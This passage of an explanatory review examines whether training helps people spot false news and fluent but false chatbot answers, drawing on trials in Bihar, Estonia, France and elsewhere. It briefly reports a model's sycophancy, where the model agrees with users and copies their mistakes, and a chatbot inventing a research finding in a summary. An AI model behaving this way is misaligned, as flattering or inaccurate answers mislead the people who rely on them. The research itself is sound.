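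It is less certain that the students became better judges rather than just more doubtful, because they improved only on the false claims. Almost everyone already believed the true claims in the first survey, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that handwashing prevents infections, so a student who had learned to doubt every unfamiliar claim would still have accepted them. Amar and colleagues reply that students in Bihar tend to trust nearly everything they hear, so a little more doubt does them good. That is reasonable for people who start out so trusting, but the same course might have a different effect on people who already doubt too much.

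The effect on parents was as large as the effect on their children, even though the parents had attended no lessons. Students had taken home summary sheets and discussed the subject with their families as homework. Parents may have learned particular facts about health rather than a general skill, since Amar and colleagues found robust evidence of spread only for judgements of health claims.

### Why did this course last?

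Badrinathan, one of the researchers in Bihar, had earlier found that an hour of training had no average benefit for adults in India. Prebunking videos and Facebook's tips worked at first, but their effects faded. An explanation of the Bihar result therefore has to cover both how the students learned the skill and why they kept it.

The result may be partly due to time, since the students had several hours to learn. Amar and colleagues note that comparable effects tend to come from long programmes, including one of six months. Spacing may also have helped. The sessions were two to three weeks apart and each went over earlier material, so the course included boosters, in line with the memory-motivation model.

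However, when asked about the biases they had studied in the second session, trained students did no better than those who had learned English. This is the kind of memory that Maertens and colleagues measured. The trained students may have kept the habit of questioning a claim after forgetting the theory behind it. Role play and homework could have built that habit by giving them practice, which a list of tips offers little of.

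The setting may matter as much as the teaching method. The students learned alongside classmates from specially recruited teachers, and the government's backing gave the course authority. They were also younger than the adults in Badrinathan's earlier trial, who had to judge political stories in the middle of an election. Amar and colleagues say they can't separate these influences. Students who attended only one session showed no benefit, and most outcomes improved only after three sessions, but the keenest students probably attended most often. Badrinathan told Schoenberger of the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that a planned study in Brazilian public schools will compare two ways of teaching media literacy to learn which works better and why.

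The full course cost about $4.84 per student. Amar and colleagues estimate it would cost less than $1 if existing schoolteachers taught it and the curriculum were already written. But they doubt it would work as well in ordinary Indian schools without the extra teacher training and the incentives to attend.

### How far the skill carries

The closest form of transfer is to new items of the same kind, and many trials have found it. In Bihar, six of the eight health claims in the first survey had not come up in class, and the result held without the other two. Players in the experiments by Leder and colleagues improved on posts for which they had received no feedback. But results can depend on the items. In the second experiment by Roozenbeek and colleagues on *Bad News*, trust in real news fell with one set of headlines and rose with another.

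The strongest evidence that training can carry over to new topics comes from the political stories in Bihar, because the students had studied only health and took the test months later. In *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, Lewandowsky and Yesilada (2021) tested a shorter lesson, a five-minute video about hasty generalisations, emotional language and attempts to set groups against each other. It used general political examples and never mentioned Islam. The 591 participants, all in Britain, then watched either an Islamophobic or a radical Islamist video. Those who had seen the lesson found both kinds less reliable, and agreed with them less, than those who had watched a video about bitcoin instead.

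The researchers had written both extremist videos to use the three techniques from the lesson, so viewers met familiar tricks on a new topic. They asked their questions straight afterwards. They also included no trustworthy video, so it is unclear whether the lesson had made viewers doubt videos in general. Lewandowsky and Yesilada also describe an earlier experiment in which people who learned how the tobacco industry had used fake experts were better at resisting the same tactic when it concerned climate change.

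Changing the medium seems to be a smaller obstacle. Maertens and colleagues taught people with a video and tested them on written posts. The students in Bihar learned in a classroom and later answered questions by telephone. But in both studies, researchers still gave people a short item and asked them to judge it.

Everyday behaviour is a harder test of training because nobody prompts people to be careful. Amar and colleagues offered students a choice between subscriptions to a newspaper and an entertainment magazine, and invited them to become "truth ambassadors" who would help correct rumours in their community. The course had no overall effect on these choices, although it made boys more willing to act. Trained students said they checked facts more often, but Brodsky and colleagues found that such self-reports are a poor guide to what students do. Facebook's tips did not measurably change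 Americans' browsing. Viewers of the Instagram video clicked through for more information more often than the control group, which shows interest in the subject but not that they went on to check other claims.

The trials in Bihar, on extremist videos, and by Maertens, Capewell, Leder and their colleagues used posts, headlines, videos and short claims, not chatbot answers, so they provide no direct evidence that a course on false news helps people catch fluent but false chatbot answers. Puppart and Aru tested people on ChatGPT's advice, but their lesson was also about ChatGPT, so their study could not measure whether news training carries over.

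Someone trained on news who then judges chatbot answers faces a new medium and often a new topic, and may find none of the tricks that a prebunk describes. A direct trial of whether the training carries over would teach people only about news, then have them judge a mixture of true and false chatbot answers weeks later. It would also need a group that took no test in between, because an early test on chatbot answers would itself teach people to check them.

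## Why a model's errors are harder to catch than false news

Courses on false news teach readers to look for cues such as an unknown publisher, emotional language, an odd web address, missing evidence or a manipulation technique. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to judge familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new challenge.

A model's error can be hard to catch because the rest of the answer is correct. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of South America's population lives in Brazil. It replies that Brazil is the continent's largest country by both area and population, with about 213 million of its roughly 340 million people. The continent's total is about 440 million, but everything else in the answer is correct. This example adapts an answer from an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and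 colleagues, 2025).

### Five cues and one wrong figure

Knowing the source of an answer doesn't help a reader find the error in it, because the same chatbot produced both the wrong total and the correct figure for Brazil. Knowing that one model makes fewer mistakes than another is a reason to trust its answers more in general, but it doesn't help the reader identify which figure is wrong.

The answer contains no emotional language either. False chatbot answers can be as dry as true ones. To get the false story about Hearst Castle's architect for their quiz, Pak and colleagues asked a chatbot for an incorrect answer that sounded like an encyclopedia entry.

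A model's answer also has no web address of its own to inspect. Many chatbots now add links, but a link to a respectable site doesn't make the answer true. In a study by Kim and colleagues, false answers as well as true ones had links to real, relevant websites, so readers had to open a link to learn whether an answer was true.

The answer cites nothing for its figures, but it would also cite nothing if the total were right, so the missing evidence doesn't show that the total is wrong. A precise figure can also look like evidence itself. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a study of poetry workshops on environmental change. According to the summary, the study had proved that poetry improves memory by 27%, but the researchers had not looked at memory. Illingworth noticed only because he was one of the researchers, and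 he thinks that a figure like 27% makes a sentence feel checked.

Models can write manipulative text if someone asks them to, but an accidental error, such as a wrong population total, need not contain scapegoating, a false choice or any other manipulation technique.

The remaining checks are what the reader already knows and whether the answer contradicts itself. Anyone who knew that South America has more than 400 million people would catch the error, but people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. If the answer also gave Brazil's share as 48%, a reader could divide 213 by 340, get 63% and see that something was wrong.

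One false answer in the experiment by Kim and colleagues claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. Three of the 12 false answers with explanations contradicted themselves in this way. Participants rejected these 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the consistent ones. The contradictions seem to have helped people notice the errors, although those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. Most people still accepted the self-contradictory answers, even though the evidence against them was on the screen.

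### How often untrained people notice

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants could ask follow-up questions and open any sources ChatGPT provided, but could not search the web themselves. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and in nine of those the participant settled on the same wrong answer. Their average confidence in those nine answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than when they accepted a correct answer (5.97).

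Thirteen errors are too few to give a reliable rate, so the main experiment is more informative. In it, 308 Americans answered eight questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, they saw a prepared response from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some responses contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, links to sources or both.

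Pak and colleagues gave 120 students a simulated chatbot for a 30-question quiz with four options per question. The chatbot gave false answers to nine questions, in either a neutral or a polite tone. The table shows the results of both experiments in the measures used for false news. A rejected false answer counts as a hit, and a rejected true answer counts as a false alarm. The values of d' and c are calculated from group averages.

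| Response | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta, answer only | 22% | 33% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Theta, with explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Theta, with links | 32% | 27% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Theta, with both | 23% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Quiz chatbot, neutral tone | about 17% | about 9% | about 0.4 | about 1.2 |
| Quiz chatbot, polite tone | about 33% | about 11% | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |

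People therefore accepted between 67% and 83% of the false answers, compared with 52.1% among the Estonian students who used ChatGPT's advice on maths puzzles.

Pak and colleagues report that students using a quiz chatbot chose the false answer in 25% of trials when the chatbot was neutral and 20% when it was polite. These seem to be shares of all 30 questions, because the students' quiz scores would otherwise be almost impossible. Only 30% of the questions came with a false answer, so students accepted about 83% of the false answers from the neutral chatbot and 67% from the polite one. The published sensitivity scores of 0.79 and 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing, apparently use the unadjusted shares. With the adjusted shares, the scores fall to about 0.64 and 0.73, so students were worse at spotting errors than reported, and politeness made a bigger difference.

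Untrained Americans in the trial of Facebook's tips did much better with news. They flagged 68% of false headlines and leaned slightly towards suspicion, with a c of −0.15. With the chatbots, every c in the table is well above zero, which means people leaned strongly towards trust. A course that only taught suspicion would therefore counteract the bias of chatbot users, but not that of headline readers.

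The comparison is not entirely fair, because both chatbot experiments used hard questions. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, which probably explains the negative values of d'. These participants also had to choose another answer if they rejected the chatbot's, whereas a person can reject a false headline without supplying a true one. The rates show what happens when people don't know the answer, and people may be much better at catching errors on familiar subjects. No experiment described here tested the same people on false headlines and false chatbot answers of equal difficulty.

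Students had reason to trust the quiz chatbot. Those without its help got 39% of the questions right, while those who had it got 68% or 69%. A student who accepted every answer would have got 70%. Students learned after each question whether they were right, so they could have worked out that the chatbot was usually correct, but not which of its next answers would be false.

### Why a conversation can be more convincing

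A model's errors may be harder to catch partly because they come up in conversation. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (2024), an early comparison, found that people considered information more credible when it came from a conversational agent than when it appeared as static, encyclopedia-style text. The effect came partly from social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone. Participants only watched or listened to what was presented as another person's search. The researchers expect a stronger effect when people hold the conversation themselves, but they didn't test this.

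In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, participants rated false health texts more credible when they appeared as a chat with a language model than when they appeared as an online article. Across true and false texts together, the two formats did not differ significantly. The chat format therefore seems to have narrowed the credibility gap between true and false texts, although people still rated true texts higher in every format. This is more worrying than an equal rise in credibility for both, which would change people's bias but not their ability to tell true from false. False texts in a discussion forum gained credibility in a similar way, which suggests that the effect comes more from the conversational format than from the language model.

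A conversational style can make even absurd claims more credible. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. The assistant then gave them false information, including that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found the more conversational version more credible. Because the assistant's information was always false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style also makes people believe true answers more.

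Students in the quiz caught about twice as many errors when the chatbot was polite, so a friendlier tone doesn't always make people more gullible. They also found the task more mentally demanding, and Pak and colleagues suggest that they paid more attention. Odd wording could also have made the students suspicious. The polite version of the story about Hearst Castle ended with the remark that the invented architect's role "warrants polite further inquiry". If the wording caused the effect, ordinary politeness might not have the same result.

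Explanations are more clearly a problem, at least when they come without links. When Theta's false answers came with an explanation, acceptance rose from 78% to 83% and average confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. The share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%. Explanations had the same effects on true answers, so they made people more trusting without making them much better at telling true from false.

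People who think they know what errors look like can also miss an error in good prose. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who said they had encountered a hallucination, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign. But people can only describe the errors they noticed. If they missed the well-written ones, poor quality will seem a better warning sign than it is. One participant recognised the difficulty: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

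### Doubting, checking and acting

People who accept a false answer may have gone wrong in different ways. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that companies and other organisations provide, and distinguishes three steps. Doubting an answer means recognising that it may be wrong or need checking. Checking means comparing it with another source, which may not reveal the error. Relying on it means letting it affect a decision. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without checking anything.

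Participants in news experiments need little reason to doubt a headline, because researchers ask them to judge whether it is true, but someone who asks an airline's chatbot about a ticket is trying to arrange a trip. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A customer could have checked the website, but would first have needed a reason to suspect the chatbot's answer.

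People can know that chatbots make mistakes without doubting a particular answer. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 82% of chatbot users had heard of hallucinations and 68% said they had encountered one, but 49% said their trust had not changed. Some trusted chatbots less when the stakes were higher. One said they would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions outside their own knowledge, but relied on it for everyday questions and purchases.

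Most research reveals little about which step fails. All 18 studies listed by Blanchard and colleagues examine reliance, but only six examine checking and only two examine doubt. If people in a trial accept fewer false answers after a lesson, they may have become more doubtful, or better at checking the answers they already doubted. Blanchard and colleagues also suggest that people might doubt certain kinds of content more, such as figures or medical advice, but they found no study that compared them.

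Kim and colleagues recorded whether people opened the links below Theta's answers. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. People opened links for 25% of the false answers and 27% of the true ones, so whether they checked had little to do with whether the answer was wrong. One would expect this if the text gave them few useful cues.

Checking often failed to correct the error, too. Participants saw a false answer with links 616 times. They opened a link in 154 of these cases and then gave the right answer in 57 (37%). In the other 462 cases they opened nothing and gave the right answer in 112 (24%). About two thirds of the right answers therefore came from participants who had not opened a link, and some must have been lucky guesses, since there were only two options. People who opened links did better, but they may also have been more careful to begin with. In the experiment by Liao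 and Sundar, nearly half of the participants checked the chatbot's claims when they could, and trust fell only among those who checked.

Someone who doubts an answer but cannot check it can still say "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that tested whether people do. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the model used in the experiments almost always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

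Without AI, participants declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, compared with only 1% to 6% when they had access to AI. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically as when people had to request it. When nothing was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for those with it. Some people must therefore have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right, so the advice did more than fill gaps in their knowledge. Average confidence, which only one experiment measured, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

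These figures don't show how often AI misleads people in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions the model would get wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered most of them correctly, though all failed on the hardest one. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly when they deferred to the AI, since its advice was usually wrong. But participants presumably didn't know that, and it can be reasonable to follow a tool that has been right about other things. No one has tested whether people would be equally unwilling to say "I don't know" if the advice were usually correct.

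The prospect of losing money led some people to set the AI's advice aside. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among those with AI, these stakes raised the share of correct answers from 7–11% to 14–17%. When consulting the AI was optional, people did so less often. But people with AI still declined to answer only 2% to 8% of the questions, compared with 21% to 41% among people who faced the same stakes without it.

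## Lessons on how language models work and fail

AI literacy training teaches people how AI models work, where they fail and how to check their answers. It covers the errors that chatbot users meet, which lessons on false news do not. People might learn, for example, that a chatbot can invent a football match and describe it in the same tone as a real one. But people who know that some answers are false may still be unable to tell which ones, and few trials have tested whether lessons about models help them do so.

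### Four minutes of reading about ChatGPT

The most direct test is a trial that Puppart and Aru ran in October 2024. They had 36 Estonian students read either a longer or a shorter text about ChatGPT before solving puzzles with its advice. Both texts began by briefly describing what ChatGPT is and what it does well, and the shorter control text ended there. The longer text explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, described how to write a good prompt, and listed weaknesses with screenshots of real mistakes. In one screenshot, ChatGPT described the Estonian statesman Jaan Tõnisson as a medal-winning wrestler. The text also warned that ChatGPT can fail at simple logic and sounds just as confident when it is wrong. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

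The puzzles were maths problems written for younger pupils, and each came with a screenshot of a real answer from ChatGPT. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and ChatGPT had made those mistakes without being told to.

Two of the wrong answers contained slips that a careful reader could spot without solving the puzzle. One puzzle gave four people's ages as 3, 8, 12 and 14, but ChatGPT's solution used an age of 6. In another, about a faulty scale, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams. Even so, 21 of the 36 students accepted the first answer and 19 accepted the second.

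The next table converts each group's average results into d' and c, as an illustration.

| | Text on how ChatGPT works and fails | Control text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Hit rate | 51.3% | 44.1% |
| False alarm rate (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| d' | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| c | 0.15 | 0.51 |

On these figures, the lesson made students more inclined to reject any advice and worse at telling good advice from bad. That would be a worse result than course B's in the worked example, where d' barely changed.

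But a trial of 36 students is too small to establish this. The averages and standard deviations that Puppart and Aru report imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in over-reliance that runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so a large benefit and some harm are both possible. The rise in under-reliance is statistically significant (d = 0.78), but it could be from about 2 to 33 percentage points. A trial this small has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is nearly a full standard deviation. To reliably detect an effect as small as the one they observed on over-reliance (d = 0.25), Puppart and Aru would have needed about 250 students in each group.

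They also excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text. This probably favoured the lesson, because it removed the least careful readers from the trained group only.

The lesson may have made students distrust ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this, since general distrust should have made students accept fewer wrong answers too, but their data don't rule it out. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7 points, and the true fall could easily have been as large as the 18-point fall for right answers. The content of the lesson also makes general distrust plausible. ChatGPT predicts likely words whether it is right or wrong, so learning this gives a reader some reason to doubt every answer but no way to tell which ones are wrong.

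The lesson advised students to ask the same question several times in different words, ask ChatGPT to explain its reasoning, and check facts in other sources. But the students were judging screenshots, so they couldn't ask follow-up questions, and the answers to logic puzzles are hard to look up. They mainly had to check the reasoning themselves, and the lesson did not lead them to spend longer on it. More time might not have helped. Students who took longer over wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but the same was true of right answers.

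### Earlier lessons about machine learning

Puppart and Aru had some reason to expect a better result. They cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin, people relied less on a model's wrong answers after reading that it performed worse on unfamiliar data. But earlier experiments of this kind used simulated AI systems, and people may respond differently to a chatbot whose answers come with fluent written arguments.

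Other early results were less encouraging. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people who could usually do the task without help still followed incorrect machine learning recommendations. They did so even when they could see that the system's confidence was very low and had the expertise to understand that information.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes a tutorial that made no overall difference to how people relied on an AI system. It helped participants who had overrated their own performance but harmed those who had underrated it. An average effect near zero can therefore hide real effects in opposite directions, and the Estonian trial had far too few students to detect such effects.

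### A two-hour workshop in a French school

Reading a text gives people no practice in using what they learn. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, a French research group (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025) gave 63 students aged 14 and 15 a set of science problems and access to ChatGPT. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, either precise or vague. Recognising a poor prompt often did not stop students from using it. They used 76% of the prompts they had judged inefficient.

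Some of the same researchers then designed a two-hour workshop, described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026). Students aged about 13 to 15 learned how language models generate text, why the answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why they shouldn't trust an answer just because it reads well. The class discussed common problems in chatbot answers. Small groups then took a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked another question.

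Two days later, the students used a chatbot to work on six science problems that the workshop had not covered. Three of the suggested prompts contained the necessary information and three left some of it out, but nobody told the students this. Other classes at the same school did the problems without the workshop.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
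| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% (difference may be chance) |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Trained students also judged the chatbot's answers better, in that their verdicts depended more on whether the prompt had been good. Untrained students scored lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own, but trained students did not.

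These results are more promising than the Estonian ones, and they don't depend on a test straight after the lesson, which can itself strengthen memory. But the comparison between groups is weaker because classes were assigned to the workshop by timetable rather than at random, and the main analysis didn't account for similarities between classmates.

The study also lost 46 of its 162 students. Nineteen did not finish all six problems, and the other 27 attended the workshop but missed the test. Those 27 absences removed roughly a quarter of the trained group and nobody from the control group. Clerc and colleagues attribute the absences to end-of-year scheduling, but if less motivated students were more likely to be away, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

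The outcome also does not directly measure whether students can catch a false statement. The poor prompts tended to produce generic or incomplete answers, and a student can notice that an answer misses the point without noticing that a sentence in it is false. A follow-up question may fill a gap, but it goes to the same chatbot, so it is not an independent check. Clerc and colleagues say that checking facts against outside sources was beyond the scope of both the workshop and the test.

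They also calculated d' for the choice of prompts, counting acceptance of a good prompt as a hit. It was 0.53 for trained students and 0.28 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the workshop mainly made students act on the problems they noticed, rather than helping them notice more. That fits the earlier study, where students used prompts they knew to be poor. This effect would also help with fluent model errors, but only when something in the answer has already made the reader doubt it.

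### Lessons that changed intentions and spending

Another way to reduce harm from errors is to steer people away from questions that chatbots are most likely to get wrong. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Members of the public helped write the lesson. One group watched it as an animation of 3 minutes 40 seconds, another read it as seven images, and a control group saw advice on healthy eating.

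Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT about seven health scenarios. Some were general questions, such as "What is gout?". Others called for clinical judgement, such as whether an uncle should treat his gout with corticosteroids.

| | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1 to 5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
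| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.71 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The animation had a fairly large effect on higher-risk questions (d of about 0.7) without putting people off general ones, and a good course should be selective in this way. But nobody in the trial read an answer from ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether anyone would recognise a false one. The knowledge test repeated the lesson's main messages, and people answered everything immediately after the lesson. People may still ask a risky question when they are worried and can't reach a doctor. Lower-risk questions can produce errors too, and the lesson may even have made people feel safe asking them.

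*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests an online tutorial called LLMimic on 274 American adults. In the tutorial, which takes about 15 minutes, people play the part of a language model going through simplified versions of three stages of training. They first predict the next word in a text, then imitate good answers to questions, and finally choose the better of two responses. After each choice they get feedback and a short explanation of an idea such as hallucination. The control group watched a video on the history of AI.

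Each participant then dealt with one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money without naming a cause, and one recommended hotels and promoted some as "featured". Participants knew that the payments weren't real. Players of LLMimic had 42% lower odds of doing what the agent wanted, though the reduction could be anywhere from 1% to 66%.

This measures resistance to persuasion, not judgement of truth. People can believe an appeal and still refuse to donate because they are short of money. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that the tutorial reduced persuasion in the ethical scenarios as well as the malicious one, so it may have made people more resistant in general. Among those who agreed to pay, players offered more to the charity than the control group did and less to the agent without a cause, which hints at a more selective effect. But these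 comparisons include only the people whom the agents had persuaded. In the hotel scenario, players rated the agent as more truthful than the control group did, but the experiment doesn't show which group was right.

The tutorial also raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy (d ≈ 0.6), but those ratings did not predict who gave in to the agents. Similarly, the French students' answers to questionnaires about AI were unrelated to their scores on the science problems.

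Training can also improve what the chatbot writes instead of how well people judge it. Models tend to agree with their users, a fault known as sycophancy. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank options in survival exercises, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People whose own rankings were poor got poorer advice. Training people to write prompts reduced how much the assistant copied their mistakes, but did not stop the mistakes from spreading. This result doesn't show whether people became better at detecting the remaining errors.

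### Learning which topics a model gets wrong

If general knowledge about models makes people doubt everything, more specific knowledge might help. For example, a person who knew that a model often fails at percentages could check those answers and trust the rest. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examine this idea in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They started from a 2023 study in which Mozannar and colleagues taught people the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5. The lesson did not make people more accurate at answering multiple-choice questions with the model's help.

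Stringham and colleagues argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, because people may know that they shouldn't trust a model and still be unable to answer the question themselves. They repeated the lesson with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Participants saw 20 questions without the model's answers and said whether they would use the model for each. They then learned about its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

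Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average gain was large (d = 0.88). But the study had no untrained group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were also far from ordinary users, although those without graduate training in computer science gained more.

The results by topic show how such a lesson can mislead. Accuracy in predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts, and the lesson had named most of the topics that improved. But accuracy fell from 50% to 8% for questions about machine learning and from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied descriptions from the lesson to questions that the descriptions didn't fit.

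Patterns worth teaching may also become harder to find as models improve. Stringham and colleagues looked for topics in school maths where a model got at least a third of its answers wrong, excluding one topic on which accuracy was zero. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such topics, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%, so someone who had learned that pattern would have had no warning about most of GPT-4o's mistakes. A lesson written for one model may also be wrong about the next, so teachers would have to keep rewriting it.

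### Practice with feedback

People who know which topics are risky know when to check, but they still have to judge whether a given answer is right. People got better at spotting false news when they practised on individual posts and learned which ones they had got wrong. No published trial seems to have trained people this way on a chatbot's accidental errors and then tested them on new answers.

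The closest evidence comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. University students first answered 30 questions on science, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed some of them with an AI adviser, GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed it to argue for particular answers, so its errors were deliberate and it defended them as persuasively as it could.

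In the third experiment, the adviser argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students and for the wrong answer in all four with others, chosen at random. Students were also randomly assigned to learn or not learn the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with great confidence (95% on average). The table shows how many students abandoned their correct answer.

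| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Feedback greatly reduced the influence of the adviser that had been wrong every time. Students who received no feedback did not become warier of it. But when the adviser had a good record, students who received feedback were much more likely than the others to accept its false answer (67% against 38%). Each group had at least 39 students, so a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

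Feedback thus taught students how far to trust this adviser, a matter of response bias, but did not clearly teach them to tell its true answers from its false ones. In the first experiment, where all 123 students received feedback, the last conversation was about a question they had been unsure of, and the adviser was right about half the time. Students adopted 82% of its false answers and 76% of its true ones. Those whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row still adopted its answer 61% of the time, even though they rated the adviser as often incorrect.

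Students could judge the adviser to some extent on questions they felt sure about. In the first two experiments combined, they adopted 84% of its true answers and 57% of its false ones in their first conversation, before the adviser had a track record. Their prior knowledge of the subject probably helped.

These results suggest that practice could backfire with an ordinary chatbot. If most of its answers are right, accurate feedback will mainly teach people to rely on it, which is reasonable on average but makes them more likely to miss the occasional error. The students in the quiz by Pak and colleagues got such feedback after every question, yet still accepted most of the chatbot's false answers. Feedback on news posts may have worked better because false posts often share visible tricks, and practice can only teach people to recognise errors that have some visible sign.

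*Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) suggests that people learn from repeated exposure to AI-generated text. However, its evidence concerns guesses about whether a machine wrote a news item, not whether the item was true. The evidence is also only that participants' average rating of how machine-like the items seemed fell, which does not necessarily mean that their guesses became more accurate.

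### How the lessons compare

| Study | What people learned | Length | Practice | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | How ChatGPT works, its weaknesses, tips | About 4 minutes | None | Acceptance of right and wrong answers |
| Clerc and colleagues | How models work and fail, how to prompt and judge answers | 2 hours | In groups, with a chatbot | Choice of prompts, follow-up questions, verdicts, final answers |
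| Ayre and colleagues | Which health questions are risky | Under 4 minutes | None | Intentions, knowledge, trust |
| Fan and colleagues | How developers train a model | About 15 minutes | Choices in the role of the model, with feedback | Whether an AI agent persuaded them |
| Stringham and colleagues | Where one model is strong and weak | Part of a session of up to 75 minutes | Before-and-after test on the same questions | Predictions of when the model would fail |
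| Jones and colleagues | How reliable one adviser was | Four short conversations | Conversations, with or without the correct answers | Acceptance of the adviser's next answer |

Only the Estonian trial tested whether a lesson helped people reject errors a chatbot made on its own without also rejecting its correct answers, and it was by far the smallest randomized experiment in the table. The larger experiments measured something else or used errors the researchers had requested.

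The French workshop was the longest lesson and gave students the most realistic practice. Its results were among the most encouraging, which fits the finding from Bihar that months of lessons worked. But the workshop also differed from the Estonian lesson in the outcome measured, the study design and the students' age, so the comparison can't show whether length or practice explains the results. A trial that gave two groups the same content, but only one of them practice, would separate the effect of practice from that of length.

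Lessons that name particular topics or questions may have more selective effects than lessons on how models work in general. After the specific lessons, Australians became warier of clinical questions but not of general ones, and Stringham's participants improved mainly on topics the lesson had mentioned. After the general lessons, Estonian students rejected more correct answers, and players of LLMimic resisted honest requests as well as dishonest ones. Four studies with such different outcomes are only weak evidence of a pattern, but it is plausible because specific knowledge gives people a reason to treat one answer differently from another. That knowledge can't help with an error on a topic where the model is usually right.

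### Lateral reading for chatbot answers

A reader who can't tell from an answer whether it is true has to check other sources. The Estonian text gave this advice in a few lines, and the French workshop left it out. Lessons that concentrate on it are already available to teachers. *AI Chatbot Claims* teaches students how chatbots produce information, then has them use lateral reading to investigate a chatbot's claims. The Digital Inquiry Group, which publishes the *Civic Online Reasoning* lessons, made it with the civics education organisation iCivics. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, a 60-minute lesson from Stanford University's CRAFT collection, teaches students to compare an AI answer with outside sources and to write prompts that produce better information.

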